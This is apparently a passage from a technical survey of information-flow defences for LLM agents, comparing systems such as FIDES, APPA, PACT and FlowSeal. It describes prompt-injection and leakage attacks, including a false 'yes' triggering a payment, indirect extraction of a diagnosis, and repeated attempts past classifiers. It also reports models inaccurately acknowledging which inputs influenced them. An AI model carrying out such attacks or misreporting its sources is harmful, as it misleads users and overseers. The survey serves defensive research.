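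Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data, but that counts as a human intervention and so can't explain its lead in the table. The lead must come from better planning, such as asking the quarantined model a question instead of opening the variable. A planner that doesn't know the policies finds out about them when a check fails, and by then its context is already tainted. (Kravchenko and colleagues start from the other end. When a check blocks a call, APPA automatically searches for a permitted way to continue.)

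GPT-4o did worse with Prudentia, which tells it the policies, than with FIDES, probably because the longer instructions confused it. They also roughly doubled its cost per task. Telling a planner that reading carries a penalty may also make it read less, and the password case shows what can happen when an agent acts on too little information. Kolluri and colleagues' scores wouldn't reveal this problem if the benchmark marked the guesses as correct.

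FIDES also didn't reliably reduce interruptions. With o3-mini, it needed 18.8 approvals for completed tasks, compared with 32.4 for the basic planner. With GPT-5, it needed about as many as the basic planner (41.3 compared with 40.4), although it completed more tasks. Prudentia needed only 7.3.

Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses a browser on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Prudentia hid the text users had posted and left the site's own buttons and text boxes visible. Attackers hijacked an unprotected agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and the model, but never hijacked Prudentia. Prudentia needed no approvals, and it completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent in every comparison because it never read the attackers' distracting instructions.

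WASP is nearly ideal for this approach because the user only asks the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither task requires reading what strangers wrote. Kolluri and colleagues report that FIDES does about as well on WASP.

Models stronger than GPT-5, a 2025 model, have since come out and may be better at guessing which variables to leave closed, but they won't be able to complete the banking tasks that depend on an untrusted file unless someone changes the label or the policy.

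### Checking arguments instead of the context

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, report a much lower score of 32% to 33% on AgentDojo tasks for "the FIDES policy" with GPT-4o. They applied the policy to AgentDojo's built-in agent, which doesn't hide anything as FIDES does, so the result should be compared with the basic planner's 38% to 41%.

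Their own policy is a more serious challenge. It lets an agent act after reading untrusted text if the user asked for that kind of action and the target of the action has an acceptable origin. In the running example, the agent could read the stranger's email and still write to the manager, because the user had asked for that. With the same built-in agent, this policy completed 57% to 62% of tasks, compared with about 50% for FIDES with GPT-4o. At most 1% of attacks took effect under either policy.

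With GPT-4o, checking where the arguments came from seems to let the agent complete more tasks than hiding text from the planner does, but it gives a weaker guarantee. In FIDES, a call labelled T comes from a model that has read nothing labelled untrusted. Under Palumbo and colleagues' policy, the stranger may have influenced whether and when the agent sent the email, and the defence depends on how good the rules for each action are.

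Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, also want checks on individual arguments. They criticise FIDES for judging each call as a whole, and say it therefore can't let a web page supply the body of an email while preventing the page from choosing the recipient. The design does allow this, since FIDES labels each argument separately, and Costa and colleagues describe almost exactly this policy. But the criticism is fair for the policies they tested, which would have let the page choose both the body and the recipient.

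Stricter checks on arguments would probably prevent FIDES from completing some tasks, such as paying a bill whose account number is in an untrusted file. Similar checks caused most of the task losses in Girrens and Wang's SPA.

Fan and colleagues' own system, PACT, gives each argument a role, such as target, command or content, and lets outside data fill only the roles that allow it. On AgentDojo, PACT stopped every attack with the three strongest of five models and completed between 38.1% and 46.4% of tasks. It assigns the roles automatically and got 87.1% of them right on 20 real tools.

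PACT also has to infer where each value came from, because its planner reads untrusted text and then writes the arguments itself. It identified the origin correctly 77.4% of the time. When the origin is uncertain, PACT uses the more restrictive label, so many of the errors may block legitimate work rather than let attacks through. FIDES doesn't have to infer the origin of a hidden value, because the planner refers to the value by name and EXPAND looks up the label that HIDE stored with it.

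## Lowering a label on purpose

Garby and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50. The account number comes from a web page, so it carries the label U, and a strict policy blocks any payment that uses it. Hiding the page from the planner doesn't help, because the payment needs the number no matter which model reads it. Either the task fails or someone decides that the untrusted number is good enough for this purpose.

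*Endorsement* means deliberately raising the trust level of data, for example after a check. *Declassification* means deliberately letting more people read confidential data. Neither changes the data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes both as controlled exceptions to the usual rules, and authorising them securely as a longstanding challenge.

Joins never remove a restriction, so some tasks can't be done without such an exception. When Garby and colleagues switched endorsement off in their banking tests, three of the 16 tasks became impossible because each required the agent to read an untrusted file and act on it.

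Their language, LLMbda, has an explicit `endorse` operation. Suppose a value has the confidentiality label s, and the program endorses it to the integrity label t. If pc is the program-counter label, which covers whatever data decided that this line of code would run, the new label is

pc ⊔ (t, s)

The value keeps s, so endorsing a secret doesn't let anyone new read it. Garby and colleagues prove that their guarantee for secrets holds for any choice of untrusted inputs and any use of `endorse`. The formula also stops an attacker from triggering an endorsement. If untrusted data determines whether the line runs, the integrity part of pc is U, and U ⊔ T = U, so the value stays untrusted.

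### Answers too short to hold an instruction

A cautious exception is to lower the label only on data too small to contain a sentence. Suppose the user wants a calendar event created only if an email requests a meeting. In Costa and colleagues' design for FIDES, the planner queries the quarantined model for a yes or no. The software running the model uses *constrained decoding*, which lets the model produce only text that fits this format. The planner reads the answer and, if it is yes, has the quarantined model extract the date and participants into a variable. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without opening it.

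The planner could also offer a list of tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email, and let the quarantined model pick one.

FIDES records the answer's type in its label, which becomes a pair (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the security label and μ the type. The types have an order of their own:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

A *bool* is a yes or no, an *enum* is one item from a fixed list, and a *string* is free text. They are ordered by how much information they can carry, which is at most log₂ n bits for an answer with n possible values.

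| Answer | Possible values | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of three tasks | 3 | 1.6 |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| An eight-digit account number | 100,000,000 | 26.6 |
| Free text | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

A policy can then accept an untrusted bool where it would reject an untrusted string. Costa and colleagues allow this because a bool limits the influence of untrusted information to one bit.

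Other designs set similar limits. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) lets a quarantined agent pass on several values at once if each has a type from an approved list, which excludes free text. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a model may propose a file path or a time interval, but the proposal stays untrusted until ordinary code converts it to a standard form and checks it against trusted data. The code then releases the value for one field of one tool call. The programmer who wrote the check vouches for the value. A valid path can still fail if the policy doesn't allow it.

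### What one bit can do

The one-bit limit applies to a single answer. Because FIDES combines types with a join, and bool ⊔ bool = bool, a context containing twenty yes-or-no answers has the same type as a context containing one. An attacker who controls all twenty can choose among about a million messages.

This is less dangerous if the attacker wants to send an instruction, because the planner sees only short answers to questions it wrote itself. The danger is greater for data. If the planner asks for an eight-digit account number one digit at a time, each answer comes from a list of ten, but the attacker can still choose the entire account number. Asking for a whole number below 100 million has the same effect in one step. A system could count the bits and stop at a limit, but the limit would have to be below 26.6 bits to keep out an eight-digit account number.

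The same arithmetic applies to secrets. *MNC* (2026), a system for limiting what a private agent discloses, gives the example of a coordinator who needs a meeting time. The coordinator may learn only whether a slot is feasible and which slot the agent selected, but not why. If the coordinator could ask about each of the 40 working hours in a week, though, the 40 short answers would reveal when the user is busy all week. Even harmless-looking output can add up. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), a trained adversary recovered full Social Security numbers from agents running on two frontier models.

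A single bit can also be all an attacker needs. Suppose a user tells the assistant to pay a supplier's $50,000 invoice if the supplier's emails confirm that the goods have shipped. The user provides the amount and the account number, and the planner asks the quarantined model only for a yes or no. A supplier who has shipped nothing writes that the goods are on their way, so the quarantined model answers yes and the assistant pays. The type limit worked as designed by preventing the supplier from changing the amount or the account, but the supplier only needed a false yes to get the money.

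Counting bits measures how many outcomes an attacker can choose from, but not how bad the worst one is. A more useful question is what would happen if an attacker picked every answer. The result could be an unwanted calendar event, which is a nuisance, or an unwanted payment, which may be impossible to recover. Kravchenko and colleagues designed one of their test policies along these lines. Their agent sorts emails after reading them in a side conversation, and the policy lets it mark an email only as "normal" or "spam", so nobody can write an email that the agent will mark "important".

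### Releasing data only on a trusted decision

Before a system releases a secret, it can check who made the decision to release it. *Robust declassification*, which Zdancewic and Myers proposed in 2001, allows a release only if no untrusted source could have influenced that decision. FIDES's "either" rule for sending mail is a version of this. It lets the planner send the summary to the manager only until the planner opens the stranger's email, because after that the stranger might have influenced the decision to send it.

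In practice the planner vouches for each release from a trusted context. If it misunderstands the user, nothing else stops the email.

The rule also leaves a gap when the decision to send a message is trusted but its text isn't. Suppose an outside contractor wrote one of the five project emails, and the user asks the assistant to send the contractor a summary of all five. In that email, the contractor instructs the quarantined model to copy a password from another email into the summary. The planner never reads this instruction, so its context label stays T and the rule allows the message with the password in it. Requiring a trusted body as well would block this message, but it would also block the summary to the manager.

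Randori, an agent from Garby and colleagues, applies a similar idea to endorsement. Its model chooses which data to endorse when it writes the program, before it reads any real data. An attacker therefore can't influence the choice, but the choice can still be bad. In both successful attacks on Randori, the agent endorsed a payment file that an attacker had rewritten.

Two-thirds of the 1,296 attacks in that test needed tools that the agent's program would never have called. Of the 423 attacks in which the program gave the attacker a realistic opening, about 0.5% succeeded. Garby and colleagues note that an attack succeeded on the same kind of task in CaMeL's evaluation. They regard such cases as a limit of information-flow control in general, since labels can't show whether a payment request is genuine.

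### Asking a person

A person can vouch for data that can't be checked by a rule. Prudentia, the version of FIDES that Kolluri and colleagues built, can ask the user for an endorsement before opening a variable. If the user agrees, the text gets the label T and the planner reads it without tainting its context. The user then makes one decision about the email with the ten-item to-do list instead of ten. Prudentia can also open the variable without asking, which makes sense if no consequential action will follow. Kolluri and colleagues credit this choice with reducing human interventions by a factor of up to 2.5 on tasks that depend on untrusted data.

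They deliberately left out a matching option for declassification. Whether someone should see private information depends heavily on the situation, so they prefer to have the user approve each disclosure.

A mistaken endorsement does more damage than a mistaken approval. If an attacker has added an eleventh item to the to-do list, a user who approves each call gets a separate chance to notice it. A user who endorses the whole email doesn't get that chance, and every later call that the attacker's text prompts will also carry the label T. The user may not be able to see the added item at all, because phishing emails like those Barracuda found hide their instructions from human readers. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screen to future work, and their experiments assume that the user judges correctly. Endorsement does have the advantage of asking the user one question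 instead of ten, because approval fatigue makes later answers less reliable.

APPA, Kravchenko and colleagues' permission system, limits each exception to one exact tool call. An authority, which may be a fixed rule, a person or another model, grants the exception by issuing a *ruling*. The ruling works once and doesn't change any label, so the next call has to pass the ordinary checks. An administrator sets limits in advance on what each authority may approve. A mistaken ruling therefore lets through one bad call within those limits.

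*Agent libOS* likewise ties each release to the exact text, the recipient and the versions of the sources behind the text, so an approval for one draft can't be reused for another.

### Letting a classifier upgrade a document

Automating endorsement would be convenient. A classifier could check each incoming email for injected instructions and mark it T if it finds none.

A stranger could then get a better label by writing more cleverly. Suppose the classifier misses 1% of malicious emails and each attempt is independent. An attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The planner then reads that email in a trusted context, so the policy checks that would have caught the attack let it pass.

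*Agent libOS* lets classifiers block an action or refer it for further review, but not permit one. A false alarm can therefore block or delay legitimate work, while an attack that the classifiers miss still has to get past the labels.

APPA gives automated judgments a little more room. An organisation may have many tools that nobody has labelled yet, and APPA treats the labels of their output as unknown instead of guessing. The agent can carry on until a check needs the missing label. At that point APPA runs a *cast*, a piece of trusted code that assigns one, and the administrator declares a ceiling on how permissive the result may be. If L is the label that APPA has already established, λ is the cast's answer and c is the ceiling, APPA requires

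c ⊑ λ

and the new label is L ⊔ λ. Since a join only adds restrictions, a cast can never improve an established label. An email that already has the label U stays untrusted whatever the cast returns.

A cast can still do harm by giving something unknown too permissive a label. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that any call that passes under APPA would also have passed if someone had labelled every tool by hand, but the proof assumes that no cast returns a label more permissive than the correct one. If a cast does, the ceiling limits the damage. For example, a ceiling of (T, employees) prevents a cast from labelling an internal document as public.

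The ceiling is less useful for integrity when there are only two levels, because a ceiling of U means the cast can never mark anything as trusted, and a ceiling of T doesn't limit the cast at all. Intermediate levels make the ceiling more useful. In one of their tests, Kravchenko and colleagues added a level between trusted and untrusted. Data at that level could be used to answer the user but not to write to the agent's memory.

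### How much APPA's exceptions help

When APPA blocks a call, it gives the agent a list of permitted ways to continue. These include getting a ruling, running a *sanitizer* (trusted code that produces a cleaned copy, for example with personal details removed) and reading the risky material in a side conversation.

The side conversation works much like a quarantined model that can use tools. Before it starts, the main agent sets the format of the answer. The support agent that reads a public issue tracker might ask for a ticket number, a severity level and the name of a component. APPA checks that the answer fits the format and discards everything else. The side conversation inherits the main agent's label, because otherwise it could be used to remove restrictions on secrets the agent had already read.

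The format check confirms only that the answer has the right format, so someone who posts on the tracker can still choose a false severity level. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore let the administrator decide whether to treat the answer as trusted.

They tested APPA with three models on AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks, and on Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office scenarios. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. APPA completed 87% to 91% of the Bench-Corp tasks, depending on the model and the prompt. With enforcement off, the same agent completed 88% to 93%, but 30% to 38% of the runs included a successful attack.

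Kravchenko and colleagues also removed parts of the system, using GPT-5.6 Luna on Bench-Corp:

| Version of APPA | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88% | 0% |
| Without side conversations | 56.5% | 0% |
| Without the list of ways to continue | 35% | 0% |

All three versions stopped the attacks, but the agent finished most of the work only when it had permitted ways around a block, which is good evidence that blocking alone isn't enough.

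APPA's agent scored 64% to 77% on AgentThreatBench, compared with 83% to 98% for an unprotected agent. Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring. On three tasks, APPA's agent usually gave a correct answer in the required format but without the exact phrase the scorer checked for.

Bench-Corp also favours APPA, since Kravchenko and colleagues designed its scenarios to exercise APPA's mechanisms. Two versions of FIDES completed only 36% to 46% of the tasks and let 26% to 35% of the attacks through. But their policies lacked many of the rules that the scenarios test, such as sending something exactly once, so the comparison is weak evidence of how FIDES would perform with better policies. The 1,320 runs also repeat only 44 task designs, so the zero is weaker evidence than the number of runs suggests.

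### Checking outgoing text against the secrets

Confidentiality labels can also be too strict when an agent has read a secret that its message doesn't use. For example, an agent that has read a medical record can't send a stranger general advice on managing stress. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with FlowSeal, which uses a separate model to check whether the outgoing text contains any of the secrets.

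The paper first shows how easily someone can get an agent to disclose private information without injecting any instructions. In its example, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and Mark's ex-wife, Emily, wants to learn it. Emily can share a page with a blank section for Jane's notes, which the agent treats as ordinary teamwork. She can also list several possible diagnoses and ask the agent to delete the wrong ones. The agent then writes nothing private, but the remaining entries reveal the diagnosis. In a third attack, Emily emails the agent asking it to reply only "completed", while a shared page contains instructions to write the details there.

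FlowSeal labels each private record with its owner and tracks which records the agent has read. Ordinary code intercepts every tool call. If the agent tries to write to someone the owner has neither approved nor banned, the code sends the relevant records and the proposed text to the checking model, which outputs one word, SAFE or BLOCKED. The model isn't given the conversation, so Emily's story about teamwork can't directly influence its answer.

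The table compares the percentage of sensitive items that leaked with the percentage under a defence that prompts the agent to follow a strict procedure for obtaining consent.

| Attack | Consent procedure in the prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared page to fill in | 52.2 | 0.5 |
| List to clean up | 75.6 | 2.3 |
| Request and disclosure on separate channels | 43.8 | 2.2 |

FlowSeal also completed 72.4% of ordinary requests that didn't call for private information, compared with 44.7% for the consent procedure. To test how much this depends on the checking model, Shim and colleagues replaced the model's answers with a fixed one. The agent completed no ordinary requests when the answer was always BLOCKED. It completed 79.4% when the answer was always SAFE, but 24.9% of the sensitive items leaked in the shared-page attack.

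FlowSeal's security depends on a model's judgment. Shim and colleagues prove that no text derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised person unless the checking model wrongly answers SAFE. If it does, the secret is disclosed, and no later check can undo that.

The model is weakest at judging paraphrases, and FlowSeal gives it repeated chances to err because an agent whose message is blocked rewrites it and tries again. Shim and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could spread one fact over several messages that each look harmless. Someone who can see whether a message went through may learn something about the secret even from a correct BLOCKED, since each decision is another yes-or-no answer about it.

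Their tests do not cover prompt injection, although the proposed text may quote the attacker and so could carry instructions aimed at the checking model. In a test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the clean-up attack caused no leaks, compared with 34.7% under another defence, but the test counted only facts that the agent wrote out word for word.

FlowSeal also withholds information that its owner is willing to share. When Shim and colleagues tested legitimate requests with an owner who consented whenever asked, FlowSeal's agent disclosed only 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61% to 86% for agents with the other defences. FlowSeal's agent asked for consent less often, and without consent the checking model had no basis for letting the records through.

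## Answering again without the untrusted inputs

Endorsement and declassification change a label without changing the text. A system can also replace the text with a version that qualifies for a better label. If the summary for the manager would be much the same without the stranger's email, the assistant can rewrite it from the four colleagues' emails alone and label the new version T.

Siddiqui and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as a remedy for label creep, and the final version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. With two labels, their method works like this:

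1. The model answers from the full context, as usual.
2. The system tests whether the trusted documents alone support that answer nearly as well.
3. If they do, the system discards the answer, and the model writes a new one from the trusted documents alone.
4. The system returns the new answer with the label T. If the test failed, it returns an answer from the full context with the label U.

A "document" can be any labelled piece of text in the context, such as an email, a web page or something the model wrote earlier. The system has to keep a separate label for each piece, because the basic planner's single label for the whole context doesn't show which pieces to leave out.

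### Testing whether the trusted documents are enough

The test in step 2 doesn't generate any text. It takes the first answer and computes how likely the model would have been to write exactly that answer after reading fewer documents. The measure is *perplexity*, which for an answer of n tokens is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the i-th token, given the prompt, the documents and the answer so far. The perplexity is 1/0.8 = 1.25 if every token has probability 0.8, and 2 if every token has probability 0.5. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every token probability 1.

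Siddiqui and colleagues define the utility of an answer as its negative perplexity, so that higher is better. Let C be the full context, L its label, and C|L′ the documents whose label is L′ or something more permissive. Then L′ is *λ-similar* to L if

utility(C) − utility(C|L′) ≤ λ

Leaving out the other documents may raise the perplexity of the first answer by at most λ, a tolerance the designer chooses. A larger λ improves labels more often but lets the new answer differ more from the first.

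The table applies the test to the running example with λ = 0.2. The perplexities are invented.

| What the model wrote first | Perplexity with all five emails | Perplexity with the four trusted emails | Rise | Label returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The project deadline is 14 May" | 1.10 | 1.18 | 0.08 | T |
| "Someone outside the company wants a copy of your top email" | 1.25 | 7.40 | 6.15 | U |
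| A request to send the top email to the outside address | 1.30 | 95.00 | 93.70 | U |

In the first row, a colleague's email also gives the deadline, so the model can answer again without the stranger's email. In the second, only the stranger's email contains the information, so the label can't improve. The third row shows a successful injection. A model that had read only the colleagues' emails would almost never write the injected request, so it keeps the label U and the policy check blocks it.

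### Searching over labels

If the only labels are trusted and untrusted, the system needs just one test, which is to answer again without the untrusted documents. Richer labels, such as sets of permitted readers, also require it to work out which documents to drop. Trying every subset soon takes a lot of computation, since 5 documents have 32 subsets and 14 have 16,384.

Most of those subsets don't need testing. Dropping a document is useful only if it improves the label, so when the system considers a label L′, it may as well keep every document that L′ allows. That leaves one set of documents to test for each possible label.

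The search starts from the label of the full context and works down towards more permissive labels. At each step it tests the next labels down, always comparing them with the full context so that small losses don't add up. If a label passes, the search continues below it, and if a label fails, the search skips everything below it. When nothing below a label passes, the search returns that label.

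Skipping is safe if utility is *monotone*, meaning that extra documents never make the answer less likely:

if C ⊆ C′, then utility(C) ≤ utility(C′)

If a set of documents isn't enough to support the answer, no subset of it is enough either. Siddiqui and colleagues prove that under this condition the search finds every minimal λ-similar label, meaning a label that passes when no more permissive label below it does.

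The search can return more than one label. Suppose Alex's agent has read Priya's email, labelled {Alex, Priya}, and Marco's, labelled {Alex, Marco}. A reply that mentions the sales figures only in passing might pass the test with either email alone. Neither label is more permissive than the other, so the search returns both. The application then picks {Alex, Marco} if the reply is going to Marco.

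Real models aren't monotone, because irrelevant text distracts them. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, describes a test in which irrelevant documents lowered scores on factual questions by 30–40%. After training designed to fix the problem, the drop was 10%. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that even random documents can sharply reduce the accuracy of strong reasoning models. Both results measure accuracy, not the perplexity of a fixed answer, but they make it likely that the search sometimes skips a label that would have passed. This can't happen when there are only two labels, because the search has none to skip.

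### How often it found a better label

Siddiqui and colleagues tested two versions of the method on Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. The prompt-based version puts the documents in the model's prompt, as agents normally do. The other uses a *nearest-neighbour language model*, which predicts the next token without the documents in its prompt, makes a second prediction by looking up similar passages in the documents, and mixes the two predictions. As a baseline, the researchers asked the model which documents had influenced its answer.

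The first of the three datasets contains 128 documents, each with its own label, that include invented Social Security numbers and birth dates. Each of its 64 questions comes with 14 documents, and often more than one combination of them is enough to answer it. The second pairs 240 trusted news articles with untrusted articles on similar topics, and GPT-4 wrote 3,465 questions about them. The third consists of 40 manually written chats in which an agent searches the web, email or a calendar. In one, the user asks for New York's population, and a trusted source and an untrusted one give slightly different figures. A better label was possible in 20 of the 40 chats.

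| Method | Invented records, exact labels found (7B / 70B) | Agent chats, labels improved where possible (7B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based search | 86% / 86% | 85% / 95% |
| Nearest-neighbour search | 53% / 58% | not reported |
| Model names its own sources | 2% / 13% | 45% / 80% |

Siddiqui and colleagues report finding the exact label in at least 75% of cases and improving it in at least 50% of cases where that was possible, but these figures describe the better prompt-based results. On the news articles, the small model found the exact label for 75% of questions and improved 57% of the labels that could be improved, while the large model improved only 39%. With a realistic search tool, which sometimes failed to find the relevant article, exact matches fell to about 64%.

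According to the abstract, the method also gave a more permissive label than the baseline, conservative propagation, in more than 85% of agent cases. That figure comes from 17 of the 20 chats where the label could be improved. Self-report improved 9 of those 20 labels with the small model and 16 with the large one, so the method's lead over self-report was much narrower with the large model.

The news results look weaker still next to conservative propagation, which labels every answer by its least trusted input. A better label was possible for only 647 of the 3,465 questions, so conservative propagation would have been exactly right for the other 81%, while the search was exactly right for 75% at best. The search replaced some labels that were too strict with others that were too permissive, which would be much worse if the system kept the original text.

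The results also depended heavily on λ, and the best value was higher for the news articles than for the invented records. For the records, adding a second filter that dropped labels contributing little on average raised exact matches from 81% to 86%. On both datasets, the researchers tested the search on a correct answer supplied in advance. In the agent chats, the model wrote its own first answer, and nearly all the errors occurred because that answer was poor. When the researchers supplied correct answers for the chats, the search made no errors.

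### Asking the model what it used

Newer evidence is discouraging for self-report, which takes little compute and, judging by the large model's 80%, might have become good enough as models improved. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models questions along with a user's suggested answer. They then removed the suggestion to see whether the model's answer changed, and compared the result with what the model had said about the suggestion's influence. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions, ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50. Nine of the models acknowledged at most 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also reported being influenced by 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

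The same researchers fine-tuned four open models on the results of such removal tests, which raised balanced accuracy to between 0.85 and 0.90. But a user's suggestion is an easier case than an attacker's email, which can include instructions about what to cite.

An attacker may not even need to plant instructions. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, had a model answer questions with citations, then copied four words of its answer into a passage it hadn't cited. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of the claims. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker, but the four planted words made it cite the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. If shared wording can move a citation, an attacker might get a false claim attributed to a trusted document by wording the claim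 like that document.

### Why a wrong estimate mostly costs quality

Suppose the stranger's email falsely says that the deadline has moved to 30 May, and the model puts that date in a 100-token summary. Without the email, the probability of the token that gives the date would fall from 0.9 to 0.01. If nothing else changed, the perplexity would rise by a factor of

90^(1/100) ≈ 1.05

from 1.25, say, to 1.31. That is well within a tolerance of 0.2, so the summary passes the test. Perplexity averages over the whole text, and the 99 ordinary tokens have hidden the one that matters.

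Siddiqui et al.'s system discards the original summary and writes another from the colleagues' emails, which give the real deadline. Relabelling the original would have given the manager the attacker's date marked as trusted. The new summary can be labelled T because the model never read the stranger's email while writing it. Siddiqui et al.'s safety argument is that the returned text depends only on documents that its label allows, even if the search makes mistakes or an attacker causes them. Ordinary software enforces this by controlling what the model reads.

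The guarantee comes from writing the answer again, not from the perplexity test. A system could instead ask the model to name its sources, or choose them at random, and the new text would be just as safe. A better test only makes the new answer more likely to be good.

A bad test hurts quality if it leads the system to leave out an untrusted document that the answer needs. Siddiqui and colleagues measured how closely answers in the agent chats overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answering again hardly changed the overlap where a better label was possible, but leaving out a necessary untrusted document lowered it by 0.31 to 0.34.

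Answering again also makes a common weakness of removal tests harmless. Removing a document shows whether the answer needed it, not whether the model used it. When Xu and colleagues added two extra copies of a passage to a prompt, a test that removed one copy at a time became much worse at telling used text from unused text, scoring between 54 and 69 on a scale where 50 is chance. That error is serious for a method that relabels the original output, but not for answering again, because if a colleague's email also contains the deadline, the new answer can take it from there.

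The argument assumes that the documents' labels are correct. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that a trusted person can endorse outside information by repeating it, as when an IT administrator confirms a command from an untrusted website. But a colleague who forwards a stranger's email to ask whether it is genuine also repeats it. If the system trusts mail from colleagues, any injection in it is then in a trusted document, and answering again won't remove it.

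### What the untrusted text can still affect

The stranger who sent the email can't put words into the new answer but can influence whether the system returns it. The test compares the trusted documents with an answer based on all the inputs, including that email, so untrusted text affects its result through an implicit flow.

With two labels, an attacker can only make the system withhold the new answer, because the trusted documents alone determine what it might contain. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this kind of attack, in which someone adds distracting material so that the label never improves. With more labels, the attacker may also influence which trusted documents the answer draws on. That choice can also be affected before the test, if a search tool returns only its top ten results and an outsider's pages push a trusted page off the list.

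Secrets are harder to protect this way. Suppose Marco asks for the sales figures, and the agent may reply to him only if its draft passes the test without Priya's email. If Priya has sent the figures, the agent quotes them in its draft, which fails the test and isn't sent. If she has written only about lunch, the agent drafts a reply saying that the figures aren't available, which passes and is sent. Marco can therefore tell whether Priya has sent the figures by whether he gets a reply, even though no reply contains any of her email.

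The leak resembles the one that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL, where a label also changed with the secret. Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2015), in *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems*, prevent such leaks by giving each label its own label, which records how sensitive the choice of label is.

In Siddiqui and colleagues' method, the choice of label depends on the whole context, so that choice would itself carry the old, restrictive label. The program-counter label in Girrens and Wang's SPA would have the same effect. If the stranger's email helped determine whether the system returned the new answer, that answer would carry the label U again. The safety argument therefore covers the new answer's content but not the decision to return it.

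To close this gap, the system can skip the test and always answer from trusted documents alone when the answer is going to a tool that requires trusted input, as Siddiqui and colleagues point out. They compare their method to *secure multi-execution*, an older technique that runs a program once for each security level and gives each run dummy values in place of data it may not access. Garby and colleagues' language for agents can express something similar, because its programs can copy or clear a conversation before querying the model again. A system that skips the test must accept the trusted-only answer even when it is much worse.

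Siddiqui and colleagues see most use for the test when nobody knows yet where an answer will go, such as when a system may store answers to reuse for other people, or someone may forward an email beyond its first recipients. The remaining implicit flow seems acceptable in such cases if the goal is integrity, but it is harder to accept if the goal is to protect secrets, especially when an outsider can ask many questions and see which ones get a reply.

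### The cost in extra model runs

With two labels, the model runs three times to produce an answer with a better label: it writes the first answer, scores it against the trusted documents, and writes the replacement. Scoring usually takes the least compute because the model can process a finished answer in a single pass.

With more labels, the system needs at most one test per label in use, provided that it records which ones it has tried. That limit grows quickly when every document has its own label, as in the invented records, because the number of combinations doubles with each document. The nearest-neighbour version needs only one extra model call per question, but it found far fewer exact labels.

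Several shortcuts reduce the computation needed. If the labels form a single scale, the system can put the most trusted documents first in the prompt. Each smaller context is then the beginning of a larger one, so the system can reuse earlier computation. It can also stop scoring an answer as soon as the perplexity is sure to exceed the limit. Since the small Llama model found exact labels in the invented records as often as the large one, a small model could run the search on a large model's answers.

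An agent that takes 50 steps might have to repeat this extra work at every step. Costa and colleagues write that their framework could include the method but leave it out for simplicity, so their AgentDojo scores don't show how many blocked tasks it would let the agent complete. *AttriGuard* (2026) applies a related idea to agents. It reruns an agent with the instructions in outside text weakened and checks whether the agent still requests the same tool call. It reports no successful attacks in tests with fixed attack texts, but the weakened text still comes from outsiders, so a call that the agent requests again can't be labeled T on that basis.

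## Estimating which inputs influenced an output

Answering again takes extra model runs and gives up whatever the untrusted text contributed. A system could instead keep the original output, estimate which inputs influenced it, and join the labels of those inputs only. If input i has the label ℓᵢ, and an attribution method gives it the score sᵢ, the output's label would be

⊔ { ℓᵢ : sᵢ ≥ θ }

The designer chooses the cutoff θ. If the scores are never negative and θ is 0, every input counts and the rule is the same as conservative propagation. Raising θ taints fewer outputs but makes the system more likely to ignore an input that influenced the output.

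In the running example, the summary for the manager would get the label T if the stranger's email scored below the cutoff. The model still read that email before writing the summary, so the label is only as reliable as the score. A *false alarm* is counting an input that had no influence, and a *miss* is leaving out an input that had some.

### Attention scores and model judges

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, tested two ways to estimate influence. The first uses *attention*, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. At each position, many attention heads each give every earlier token a weight. Zhong and colleagues score the influence of input token i on output token o as

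Σ | a × ∂L/∂a |

Here a is the weight that a head gives to token i when the model generates token o, L measures how unlikely token o is under the model, and the sum covers all heads and layers. The score approximates how much less likely the output would be without token i.

The attention weights of GPT-4o and Claude aren't available, so Zhong and colleagues ran the transcripts through a small open model and used its weights instead. They scored 3,424 pairs of inputs and tool calls relative to the highest-scoring token in each transcript. Between 74% and 86% of the unrelated inputs scored below 0.2, but so did 14% of the related inputs when the agent ran on GPT-4o and 44% when it ran on Claude. A cutoff at 0.2 would have missed all of those related inputs. They therefore trained a small neural network on the attention statistics, and it was right 81% of the time on test data.

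The second method is a *model judge*. The system puts numbered markers around each region of the context and asks another language model which regions matter for the next step.

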